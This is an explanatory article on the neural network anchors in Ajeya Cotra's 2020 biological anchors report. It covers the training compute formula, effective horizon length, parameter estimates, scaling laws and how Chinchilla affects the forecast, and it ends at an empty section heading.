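# Effective horizon length and the three neural network anchors in Cotra's biological anchors report

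## The training compute formula and the size of a brain-scale model

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a long draft report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. AI is transformative, whatever its design, if it changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2021), Cotra described this as growth becoming ten times faster, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The draft dates from July 2020. Cotra published it on the forum LessWrong that September and warned in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that the estimates were still "very much in flux".

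Earlier forecasters, among them Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap. Such a computer does nothing useful without the right program. Machine learning finds that program through training, which means running a system over and over and adjusting it. Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. That system learned to play Go by training on about 5 million games. Cotra set out to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020.

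A transformative model here is a single trained model whose many copies would together have the required impact. Cotra told Filan that this is a proxy. Several specialised systems might transform the economy before any one general model could, and a shortage of data or training environments might delay a model even after someone could afford the computation to train it.

Cotra's estimates of the computation start from six "anchors": the lifetime anchor (the computation one brain performs while growing up), the evolution anchor (the computation of all our ancestors' nervous systems), the genome anchor (a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes), and three neural network anchors, for short, medium and long effective horizons. Cotra gives most of the weight to the three neural network anchors, which are also the least biological of the six. Epoch AI, a research group that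 published a guide to the report, notes that they match no process in nature and are better described as the computation needed to train a model as good as a brain.

### The formula and its units

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set during training. A forward pass is a single run of the network that turns an input into an output, such as a stretch of text into a guess at the next word. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

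Hardware can run the same network slowly or quickly, so operations per second of clock time are a poor measure of how large a "mind" the network is. Cotra therefore uses subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read about 3 to 4 words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process 3 to 4 words. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's illustration that a model performing 1,000 times as many operations per second as the brain, but also processing 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, matches the brain in FLOP per subjective second. Brysbaert (2024) supports the reading speed used here. It pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, or just under four a second.

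With these units Cotra writes the cost of training as a product of three terms:

Training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

- F is the computation the model performs, in FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per effective horizon: roughly, how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped.
- KP^α is the number of effective horizons of data that training requires. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants.

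The subjective seconds cancel between the first two terms and the horizons cancel between the last two, which leaves FLOP. For example, a toy model that performs 1e9 FLOP per subjective second and has a horizon of 10 subjective seconds uses 1e10 FLOP per horizon. If it needs a million horizons of data, training takes 1e16 FLOP.

### F: how much computation the model performs

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does. The method Carlsmith relied on most counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 FLOP per signal for a simple model of its effect on the receiving neuron, and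 up to 100 to cover possible complications. This gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. Including what happens inside the neurons need not change this range much, because there are only about 1e11 neurons, and even a million FLOP per second for each comes to 1e17.

According to the Open Philanthropy summary, Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough for the task, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 1e21. The other methods show how imprecise this estimate is. Scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gives 1e16 to 1e20, though Carlsmith was very unsure of those figures. But noise and redundancy among neurons suggest that modeling every cell and synapse may be more detail than necessary.

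The brain figure estimates how much compute would be enough for AI, assuming the right software, but it doesn't set a minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

Cotra took 1e15 FLOP per subjective second as the central estimate for the brain and raised it by one order of magnitude, to about 1e16, for a transformative model. Cotra explained to Filan that this increase is the net result of two adjustments. A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might lower the requirement by a factor of ten. But the things people build tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than the things evolution produces, which raises it by about a factor of 100. Eyes, for example, resolve far more detail than cameras, take up less space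 and take less energy to make. Solar panels are a more mixed case, since they turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but cost far more to manufacture.

That step is a judgement, and it is dated because Cotra made it for the architectures of 2020 and expected them to improve. The distribution around 1e16 is therefore very wide. Cotra added about two orders of magnitude to its standard deviation at this step alone, so values of 1e14 or 1e18 would not be surprising.

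When Filan asked which input was most important to get right, Cotra named the brain estimate, because every anchor uses it. In the neural network anchors, an error in F affects training compute both directly and through the parameter count P, which Cotra derives from F. A tenfold increase in F brings a tenfold increase in P, which raises the amount of training data, so total training compute grows by more than a factor of ten.

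### P: how many parameters the model has

To get from F to P one needs to know how much computation a network performs with each of its parameters. Cotra splits this into two factors. The first is the number of operations per parameter in one forward pass, which for typical architectures lies between 1 and 100. (Networks with higher ratios mostly process images, and Cotra thought them less representative of a transformative model than language models.) The second is the number of forward passes per second at human speed, which Cotra puts at 0.1 to 10, on three grounds:

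- Each synapse in the brain experiences a firing event about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If parameters are broadly like synapses, the network should use each one about that often.
- People speak about 2.5 words a second in conversation, read about 4 and type slightly more than 1. A language-based model that handles one token (a word or piece of a word) per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up.
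- Human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, and closer to 100 for fighter pilots and the best video game players. If every pass is an action, matching them takes 4 to 10 passes a second.

Each ground relies on a different analogy, and only the language analogy resembles how today's leading models work. Their estimates still agree to within about an order of magnitude, which is close for this subject.

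Multiplying the two factors gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing 1e16 by that range gives 1e13 to 1e17 parameters, with a logarithmic midpoint of 1e15. Cotra chose a lower figure, expecting researchers to use fewer parameters where they could because smaller models need less data. Cotra shifted the whole distribution for F down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30. The result centres on about 3e14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

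An estimate of 3e14 parameters looks a little low for a plain language model, even on Cotra's own figures. In a simple feedforward network, where data flows straight from input to output, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per pass. At four passes a second, that is 8 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing 1e16 FLOP per second by 8 gives about 1.2e15 parameters, four times the central estimate. The network would have to make about 17 passes a second to bring the number down to 3e14, which is faster than any of the three grounds supports. The factor of four is small compared with the uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

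### Whether parameters still follow from computation

The derivation works only if computation and parameters rise together. In a feedforward network, doubling the operations per pass requires doubling the parameters. Convolutional networks, common in image processing, apply the same parameters at many places in an image and so perform more operations per parameter, but this ratio stays roughly constant as the networks grow. Cotra reports broadly similar behaviour for recurrent networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

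Designers can depart from the ratio. Deep Blue, the chess computer, combined a great deal of computation with a small set of learned values. Cotra's example of the opposite case was GShard, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters in each pass.

In 2020 that could be treated as a minor point, but mixture-of-experts designs are now common among the largest models. They replace some of the network's layers with many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. The computation needed for a pass depends on the parameters in use, while the knowledge the model can store depends on all of them. Designers can therefore add experts with little extra computation. According to the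 *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of this Korean model increased the number of experts from 192 in the previous version to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion.

The two largest models in the table below take this furthest. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) gives the figures for Alibaba's model, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives those for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. The last column is the number of operations, at two per active parameter, divided by the total number of parameters.

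| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per parameter per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 0.55 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 0.07 |

All four fall below the lower end of Cotra's range of 1 to 100. Developers have also moved the ratio in the opposite direction from what Cotra expected, towards more parameters for a given amount of computation. P, which followed from F in 2020, is now partly a design choice. A model with F at 1e16 and the proportions of Kimi K3, running at four passes a second, would have about 1.2e15 active parameters and more than 3e16 in total, a hundred times Cotra's central estimate. It is unclear which of the two numbers belongs in the formula, because the usual ratio assumes a network that uses all its parameters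 on every pass.

Real models have far fewer than 3e14 parameters, whether total or active. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, described it in October as the largest open model in the world. Cotra's central estimate is about 100 times its total and nearly 3,000 times its active parameters. Developers of closed models seldom publish sizes, but Elon Musk said the then-planned Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, a fiftieth of Cotra's estimate. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported this as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

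The gap is larger when measured in computation. At two operations per active parameter, Kimi K3 performs about 2e11 FLOP per pass. At four tokens a second, that is roughly 8e11 FLOP per subjective second, about 12,000 times less than Cotra's F of 1e16 and about a tenth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. This somewhat understates the model's computation, since current systems write out long intermediate reasoning where a person would simply think. If Kimi K3 writes 50 tokens for each second of human thought, the figure rises to 1e13, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Moonshot AI reports on its Kimi site that the model built a working compiler for graphics chips from scratch, which is a substantial engineering task. Kimi K3 is not transformative in Cotra's sense, so 1e16 could still prove right. But it does skilled work with a thousandth of that computation, even after allowing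 for written reasoning, and this is a reason to take the lower half of Cotra's distribution for F more seriously than the upper half.

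## What effective horizon length measures

The three neural network anchors share the same distributions for F and P and differ only in H, the effective horizon length. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty about these anchors and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years. That range covers about eight orders of magnitude, and training compute in the formula is proportional to H.

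### The definition

Cotra's definition, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, makes effective horizon length (H) the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear, at a chosen level of confidence, whether a small change to its parameters improves or worsens performance. Training is a long series of such changes, and when feedback is noisy or slow, it takes more data to find out which ones help.

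Suppose two customer-service models differ by one slight adjustment. Customers rate each call from 0 to 10, the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the adjusted model earns 0.1 points more on average. For the difference to reach twice its standard error, each model has to handle about 3,200 calls. That number rises to about 12,800 if the standard deviation doubles, or to about 32,000 if only one customer in ten leaves a rating. If calls last twice as long, the same comparison takes twice as much data.

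Cotra lists noise, sparse feedback, delay, biased feedback, and rare but very important inputs as things that lengthen the horizon. If an adjustment to the model affects only emergency calls, and one call in a thousand is an emergency, 999 out of 1,000 calls carry no information about the adjustment.

Predicting the next word is at the short end of the scale. Each token a language model predicts can be scored immediately against the actual next token, so the horizon is close to one token, a fraction of a second at human reading speed. Running a company is near the long end. A decision to enter a new market may take years to succeed or fail, luck affects the outcome, and a company makes only a few such decisions. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a study from Epoch AI, contrasts running a company with balancing a pole on one's hand, which gives feedback in less than a second, and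 puts the gap between their horizons at up to eight orders of magnitude.

### Units

Taken literally, the definition does not give the number the formula requires. The figure of 3,200 calls depends on the size of the adjustment and the level of confidence, and a smaller adjustment would take more calls. Similarly, one token is not enough to tell which of two nearly identical language models is better, yet the horizon of language modeling is supposed to be about one token.

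Readers of the draft objected that H changes units. It starts as an amount of data, becomes a number of subjective seconds, and enters the formula as subjective seconds per sample. Connecting these requires two conversions.

The first conversion, from data to subjective seconds, relies on the speed at which people take in the same data. This works for text, speech and video games, but it is much less clear how fast a person would take in raw gene sequences, for example.

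Converting this to seconds per sample requires a reference problem. Cotra drew K and α mainly from studies of language models and similar problems, where every data point provides feedback. H is the amount of experience in the new problem that is as informative about a small change to the model as one data point in the reference problem. Suppose it takes 3,200 tokens to judge a change to a language model, and 3,200 calls of five minutes each to judge an equally useful change to the customer-service model. One call is then as informative as one token, so H for customer service is 300 subjective seconds. The size of the change and the level of confidence cancel out.

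Cotra used the length of an average call as a conservative estimate of the horizon for customer service, but guessed that the true horizon was much shorter. A large part of the training would go into learning to produce sensible English, which has a horizon closer to one token.

In a summary posted under Cotra's announcement, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a simple version of the exchange rate, which counts one run through the effective horizon as one data point. Shah noted that estimating the scaling law from reinforcement learning instead, where a system acts and receives rewards, could change the results by about one order of magnitude. That change is small compared with the range of H.

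### Episodes, context windows and task time horizons

H differs from the length of an episode, which is one complete run of a task. A game of Dota 2, a team combat game, lasts about 20 minutes, but according to Cotra, OpenAI's bot learned to play well with a horizon of only about 2 minutes. Its fast combat tactics were good enough to make up for mediocre whole-game strategy.

Designers of reinforcement learning systems set this kind of horizon with a discount factor, γ, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed. Shah takes the effective horizon to be the smaller of the actual horizon and 1/(1−γ) steps. A γ of 0.99, for example, gives a horizon of about 100 steps. Cotra's H also depends on how noisy and sparse the rewards are. The Dota bot was trained with a two-minute horizon of the discount-factor kind, so its H in Cotra's sense could be longer.

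The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or eight to nine minutes of reading at four tokens a second, but during training it was still scored at every token. A longer window lets a model use information from further back, but doesn't by itself delay the feedback.

Today, effective horizon length (H) is most easily confused with the task time horizon of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a set success rate. METR (2026) stresses that this is the amount of continuous human labour the AI can replace, not how long the AI can work on its own. It measures what a finished model can do, while H is an input to the estimate of the compute needed to train one. For example, GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next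 token, with an effective horizon of well under a second, but by the figures in AI Futures Project's post, it had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person a minute.

Effective horizon length and METR's time horizon may still be causally linked. AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, suggests that models do badly on long tasks because they practise mostly on short ones, which take little compute to run and are easy to grade. If so, training with longer horizons would be one way to raise METR's number. But the two numbers would still measure different things, and a model could have a task time horizon of one day without any training at an H of one day.

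### Does H belong to the task or to the training?

People who use Cotra's formula disagree about what effective horizon length (H) measures. Some treat it as a property of the task. On this reading, working as a personal assistant has a longer horizon than summarising a document, even if the models for both tasks start from the same training on text. Forecasters expect the assistant to arrive later, and H is the only term in the formula that can easily account for the difference. Others treat H as the average number of subjective seconds per data point in a particular training run, whatever the model is later used for.

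Cotra's definition fits the training view somewhat better because it concerns the data a model processes. But the formula describes training a model on a single transformative problem, where both views give the same number. The numbers differ when developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then adapt it. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives the example of language models, whose initial training has a horizon of one token. The later stage, in which the model learns from people's ratings to produce answers they prefer, arguably has a longer one. The paper proposes splitting training into phases, estimating each phase's compute from its own horizon, and adding the estimates, but it did not test this.

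The training view is the right one for calculating compute. If most of the training happens on short problems, using the final task's natural horizon overestimates the compute required. But the training view means one can no longer find H from how long a task's results take to arrive. One has to know how developers will train the model, and in 2020 nobody knew that for a transformative model.

### Averaging over mixed horizons

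Even a single problem usually mixes horizons. Cotra gives the example of StarCraft, in which players use their reflexes all the time, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the game as a whole. To show how such a mixture averages out, Cotra imagines an agent with a complicated body that earns a reward only for moving left for 10,000 timesteps. Learning to move at all is hard but gives feedback at every step. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps per attempt but is very simple. If the agent needs N data points for moving and M for choosing the direction, then

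H = (N × 1 + M × 10^4) / (N + M)

If N is 1,000,000 and M is 100, H is about 2 timesteps, even though the task takes 10,000. If M is 10,000, about 1% of the total, H rises to about 100.

The same arithmetic supports a much more pessimistic view. Suppose that 1% of a transformative model's data points need a horizon of 1e8 seconds, or about three years, because the model must learn to acquire complex skills over long periods. H is then at least 1e6 seconds, however short the other 99% are. Cotra notes that spreading the data evenly across orders of magnitude also raises the average. For a range from one second to 1e9 seconds, the average is about a year and a half.

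This argument depends heavily on what "1% of the data" means. Cotra's calculation uses the number of data points. If 1% of them last three years and the rest last one second, the three-year data points take up 99.9999% of the training time. If they instead took up 1% of the training time, H would be 1.01 seconds. The important question is therefore how many separate long experiences a model needs.

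Between these views Cotra places a model in which skills learned over short periods partly transfer to longer ones. A fraction q of the data points has the shortest horizon, one second. The same fraction of the remainder has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to 1e9 seconds, which takes whatever is left:

H = Σ (k = 0 to 8) q(1−q)^k × 10^k + (1−q)^9 × 10^9

Cotra gives the results for q = 0.8 and q = 0.2, and the other two rows of the table follow from the same sum.

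| q | Effective horizon length |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 seconds |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes |
| 0.5 | 25 days |
| 0.2 | 4.4 years |

Each step up makes the horizon ten times longer and multiplies the number of data points by roughly 1−q. At q = 0.9 these effects cancel, and every level contributes about a second. At any lower value, the longest horizons contribute the most. With q at 0.8, more than half of the 15 minutes comes from the data points at 1e9 seconds, which make up about one in two million of the total. If the series stopped at 1e8 seconds, H would be half as long. Nobody knows how to measure q, so the model mostly shows how little we can learn from the average without knowing about the rarest and longest experiences. Cotra was initially most sympathetic to the view that long horizons dominate, but ended up very uncertain.

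### Do data needs grow in proportion to H?

The formula assumes that doubling the horizon doubles the data required. Readers of the draft asked where this assumption came from, since the relation might be logarithmic or exponential, and might differ between image recognition and reinforcement learning. Cotra agreed that this uncertainty was a big deal, and it was one reason she gave more weight both to the short-horizon anchor and to the possibility that training takes more compute than any of the anchors imply.

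Cotra expected training compute to grow in proportion to horizon length in clean artificial cases, such as an Atari game with a blank screen inserted between every two frames. A model would have to process twice as many frames for the same experience, so training compute should double. This is plausible, but blank frames only add length. When a task is long because it involves many actions, there are also more actions that could have caused the final result. Working out which ones deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem.

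In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) isolated this problem in a toy experiment. Their agent labels handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. A correct label earns a reward of 1 immediately, and each digit is unrelated to the last. The researchers varied how far back the learning algorithm spreads the credit for each reward. At a horizon of h = 1, only the label that earned the reward gets credit. At longer horizons, earlier labels also get some credit, with the discount factor set to γ = 1 − 2/(h+1). They varied h from 1 to 256 and the size of the network from 1/64 to 8 times the default, and trained for about 34 million labels.

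In this setting any credit given to earlier labels is pure noise. Hilton and colleagues calculated how much noise it adds to the gradient, the estimate of how to adjust the parameters. Its variance is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π is the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the bracket is zero, and for large h it is close to h. Averaging over twice as many samples makes up for a doubling of the variance, so the amount of data should be a fixed part plus a part that grows in proportion to h.

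The researchers counted the labels needed to reach 99% accuracy, and the counts followed this pattern closely. The fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. At very short horizons, a longer h even reduced the data required. The researchers suspect that poorly tuned settings caused this.

The fixed part of the data requirement makes a large difference when the horizon h is short. If a task takes 1,000 + 10h samples, going from h = 10 to h = 20 adds only 9% to the data, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 nearly doubles it. Assuming that data is proportional to horizon length therefore overstates how much more data is needed to lengthen a short horizon, and the assumption becomes accurate only once the fixed part is negligible. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

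They also found that a model of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1 to make efficient use of compute. A longer horizon is a plausible explanation, but they did not measure Dota's horizon separately. Their controlled test stops at 256 steps, whereas Cotra's long-horizon range extends to 1e9 subjective seconds. The test also leaves out sparse rewards and exploration, the search for actions that earn any reward at all.

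When a model has to find rewards by exploring, the training it needs can grow much faster than the horizon length. Suppose it gets a reward only if it makes every choice in a series correctly, and each choice has two options. A model that starts by guessing will succeed about once in a million attempts if there are 20 choices and about once in a trillion if there are 40, so doubling the length makes success about a million times rarer.

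More recent work on language models also suggests that longer tasks can cause problems beyond a proportional increase in training compute. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in the number of actions required. Longer sequences alone made training severely unstable, which they attribute to exploration and credit assignment. Training on shortened versions restored stability and produced models that also did better on the long versions. Cotra's formula has no term for failed training runs. It would assign more compute to a longer task, even where training on a shorter version may be the practical solution.

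*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reaches a tentative negative conclusion about using H in forecasts. Theory gives some support to a link between horizon and compute, but the experimental evidence is inconclusive. H could be estimated by measuring how training scales on the task, but this takes many careful experiments and works only for known training methods, and even leading laboratories have made mistakes doing it. Estimating H from how long the feedback takes probably gives too high a figure. A person learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback within days or weeks, and nobody knows how to divide such a task into shorter ones and weight them. In the discussion below the study, its author recommends keeping a broad distribution over short, medium and long horizons, as Cotra did, and perhaps giving more weight to short ones, because researchers have so often turned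 long problems into short ones.

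## From the data scaling law to three compute estimates

The remaining term in the formula is KP^α, the number of effective horizons of data that training takes. Cotra extrapolated very far to estimate it. The largest models in the main study behind the estimate had about 1.5 billion parameters, and Cotra applied the scaling law to a model with 3e14, about 200,000 times as many.

### Where α and K come from

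Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on varying amounts of text. Test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, fell along power laws as parameters, data and compute grew.

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it, and some size in between gives the lowest loss. In Kaplan's experiments, the best size grew as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so data grew as C^0.27. Data therefore grew with the number of parameters, P, as P^(0.27/0.73), or P^0.37. A model ten times larger would need 2.3 times as much data.

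The same study also gives a higher exponent for how much data a larger model needs to keep overfitting from holding it back. A model overfits when it memorises its training text instead of learning general patterns. The data needed grows as about P^0.74, or 5.5 times for every tenfold increase in model size.

Other evidence implied an even higher α. Many theoretical results make data needs proportional to parameters (α = 1). *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) reported results that imply an α of about 1.39 across several kinds of task. But its experiments measured the amount of data at which a model can no longer overfit, and they did not use regularisation, the standard techniques for discouraging memorisation. Cotra gave more weight to Kaplan's experiments because they used regularisation and measured the data needed to reach a given accuracy, which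 is closer to what the forecast requires.

Cotra's central estimate for α is 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. That leaves roughly a one in six chance that data has to grow at least as fast as parameters. The constant K sets the overall level of the law, and Cotra estimated it from the data that real language models used. Its distribution is wide, partly because it also has to account for how many times a model goes over the same data. Cotra uses a K of 1700 in a worked example.

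### A worked example

The example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. People need several hours to learn a new game well, and Cotra sets H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. The model should be larger than a bee's brain but can be smaller than a mouse's. A mouse brain has about 1e12 synapses, which suggests about 1e12 FLOP per second. Cotra takes a tenth of that, so F is 1e11, and sets P at 3e9. The calculation then runs:

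- Data: 1700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e10 horizons of one hour each
- Compute per horizon: 3,600 × 1e11 = 3.6e14 FLOP
- Total: about 2e25 FLOP

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra called optimistic for 2020, the training run costs about $200 million. Given that cost and how little the model would be worth, Cotra was not surprised that nobody had trained one yet. The training data comes to about 7 million years of play, compared with 400,000 years for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

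The report prints 1e11 as the value of P, apparently by mistake. That value would give 4e26 FLOP and a cost of nearly $4 billion, so the stated result must come from P = 3e9.

### The three ranges and their totals

Cotra divides the possible values of H for a transformative model into three ranges, each spanning three orders of magnitude. The lowest value overall, one subjective second, is close to the horizon of the shortest problems researchers were solving in 2020. The highest, 1e9 seconds or about 32 years, is longer than our ancestors took to grow up and reproduce. The distribution within each range is log-uniform, so every order of magnitude is equally likely and the median is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

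The report's text has the long range starting at 8.8 hours, but this must be another slip. A range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would span four and a half orders of magnitude and have a median of about two months. Cotra gives a median of one year, which fits a range that starts at 1e6 seconds.

At the central estimate of 3e14 parameters, the data term is 1700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14 horizons. Multiplying by 1e16 FLOP per subjective second gives 6.5e30 FLOP for each second of H. The table compares the resulting totals with Cotra's stated medians and those in Epoch AI's guide.

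| Anchor | Range of H (subjective seconds) | Median H | Total from the formula (FLOP) | Cotra's median | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1e3 | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 | 1e32 |
| Medium | 1e3 to 1e6 | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| Long | 1e6 to 1e9 | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 | 1e37 |

Putting the printed inputs into the formula does not reproduce the printed medians. Cotra's figures are lower than the formula's by factors of about 20, 7 and 2, and Epoch AI's are lower by factors of about 2, 7 and 20.

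Some of this discrepancy looks like rounding. Each median should be 1,000 times the one before, because H rises by that factor at each step, but Cotra's medians rise by a factor of about 3,000 and Epoch AI's by about 300. Medians of 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would have the right spacing and lie within a factor of about three of every figure in both columns.

The formula is still about seven times too high, most likely because of K. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 1.75e11 parameters, K = 1700 requires 1.7e12 training tokens, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 3e11. Keeping the same exponent and fitting K to GPT-3's actual training run gives a K of about 300 and totals of 4e31, 4e34 and 4e37 FLOP. These totals match Cotra's medians, but that doesn't prove Cotra calculated them this way. Combining wide, skewed distributions can also move a median away from the product of the central values.

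A smaller omission has the opposite effect. For each subjective second, the formula counts only the compute needed to run the model (the forward pass), but training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. Hilton and colleagues count the backward pass as twice the compute of a forward pass, so the formula, taken literally, underestimates training compute by a factor of three.

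These discrepancies are small compared with the estimates themselves. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, took about 2.5e24 FLOP. Even Cotra's short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP is 4 million times that. The brain estimate, F, affects the total more than K does. With α at 0.8, a tenfold increase in F multiplies the total by about 63.

### What Chinchilla changes

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, called the exponent α into question. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that the best model size grows as about C^0.5, where C is training compute. This makes α equal to 1, so doubling the size of a model means doubling its data.

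The two studies disagree largely because of the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the model at each step. Developers lower it gradually over a run. According to *Scaling Laws*, all of Kaplan's runs followed a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens. Training on fewer tokens therefore looked less effective than it was, which biased the results towards large models trained on relatively little data.

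Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion for DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but four times as much data, and it did better than both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

If the old and new laws agree at GPT-3's size, changing α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data needed at 3e14 parameters by (3e14 / 1.75e11)^0.2, or about 4.4. Moving from the short range of H to the long one multiplies compute by a million, so the exponent matters far less than the choice of horizon length.

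But the laws do not agree at GPT-3's size. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 21.2 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, or about 21 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Chinchilla therefore changed the level of the law as well as its slope. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model with 3e14 parameters would need about 6.4e15 data points, which is 10 times what K = 1700 gives and 55 times what the law that passes through GPT-3's actual training run gives.

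The effect can be even larger, depending on the starting point. When a forecaster put the Chinchilla figures into a rebuilt copy of Cotra's model, the median compute requirement rose about 300-fold, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. That copy had started from only 1.6e11 data points for a trillion-parameter model, which implies a K of about 40. H is still the largest uncertainty, but the data law also matters, because a 300-fold increase is nearly as large as the difference between one horizon range and the next.

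One also cannot update α and leave K unchanged. Keeping K at 1700 while raising α to 1 would multiply the data needed at 3e14 parameters by nearly 800, because the two laws would agree only for a model with one parameter.

### Why a better training recipe lengthens the forecast

Chinchilla showed how to get a better model from the same compute, yet it raises Cotra's compute estimates. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, shared the paper's abstract on the AI Alignment Forum and suggested that it had implications for Cotra's report. The discussion that followed explains why the estimates rise.

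Jacob Hilton, who led the reinforcement learning study, replied that data now appeared to grow in proportion to parameters. If transformative models were 100,000 times larger than current ones, they would need 10 times more compute than Cotra had estimated. Hilton thought this would move the forecast a few years later for people who put weight on the neural network anchors.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded AI Futures Project, expected the opposite, because the earlier recipe had turned out to be wasteful and any given level of performance would now take less compute to reach. Hilton thought this effect was much smaller. The discovery would have to be worth several years of progress beyond what people already expected to cancel the delay, and Hilton didn't think it came close.

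nostalgebraist agreed with Kokotajlo about the real world and with Hilton about the model. Chinchilla should bring transformative AI closer, unless developers run short of data. But Cotra's parameter count is fixed, because it comes from the computation a brain performs. The model asks when developers will be able to afford to train a network of that size, whatever smaller networks can do by then.

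Judging progress toward Cotra's transformative model by parameter count can give odd results. Chinchilla performs better than Gopher, but it has about 4,300 times fewer parameters than the transformative model, while Gopher has about 1,100 times fewer.

Kokotajlo's solution was to lower the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. This is the consistent way to put the gain into the formula, but it is hard to say how far to lower the estimate, because language models' test losses don't show how many parameters would match a brain.

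The gain from a better recipe could also be counted as algorithmic progress. Cotra's compute totals assume the algorithms of 2020, and she allows for later improvements separately by halving the compute required every two to three years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the forecast, finds that this allowance was the forecast's biggest error. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. At the faster rate, about 16 months of progress would offset a 4.4-fold increase in data needs.

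nostalgebraist also pointed out that Cotra's distribution for α was already broad, with substantial weight on values of 1 and above, so the result was less of a surprise to the model than it first seemed. That is a fair defence of the exponent. It does not cover the change in the number of tokens per parameter.

### How firm the exponent is now

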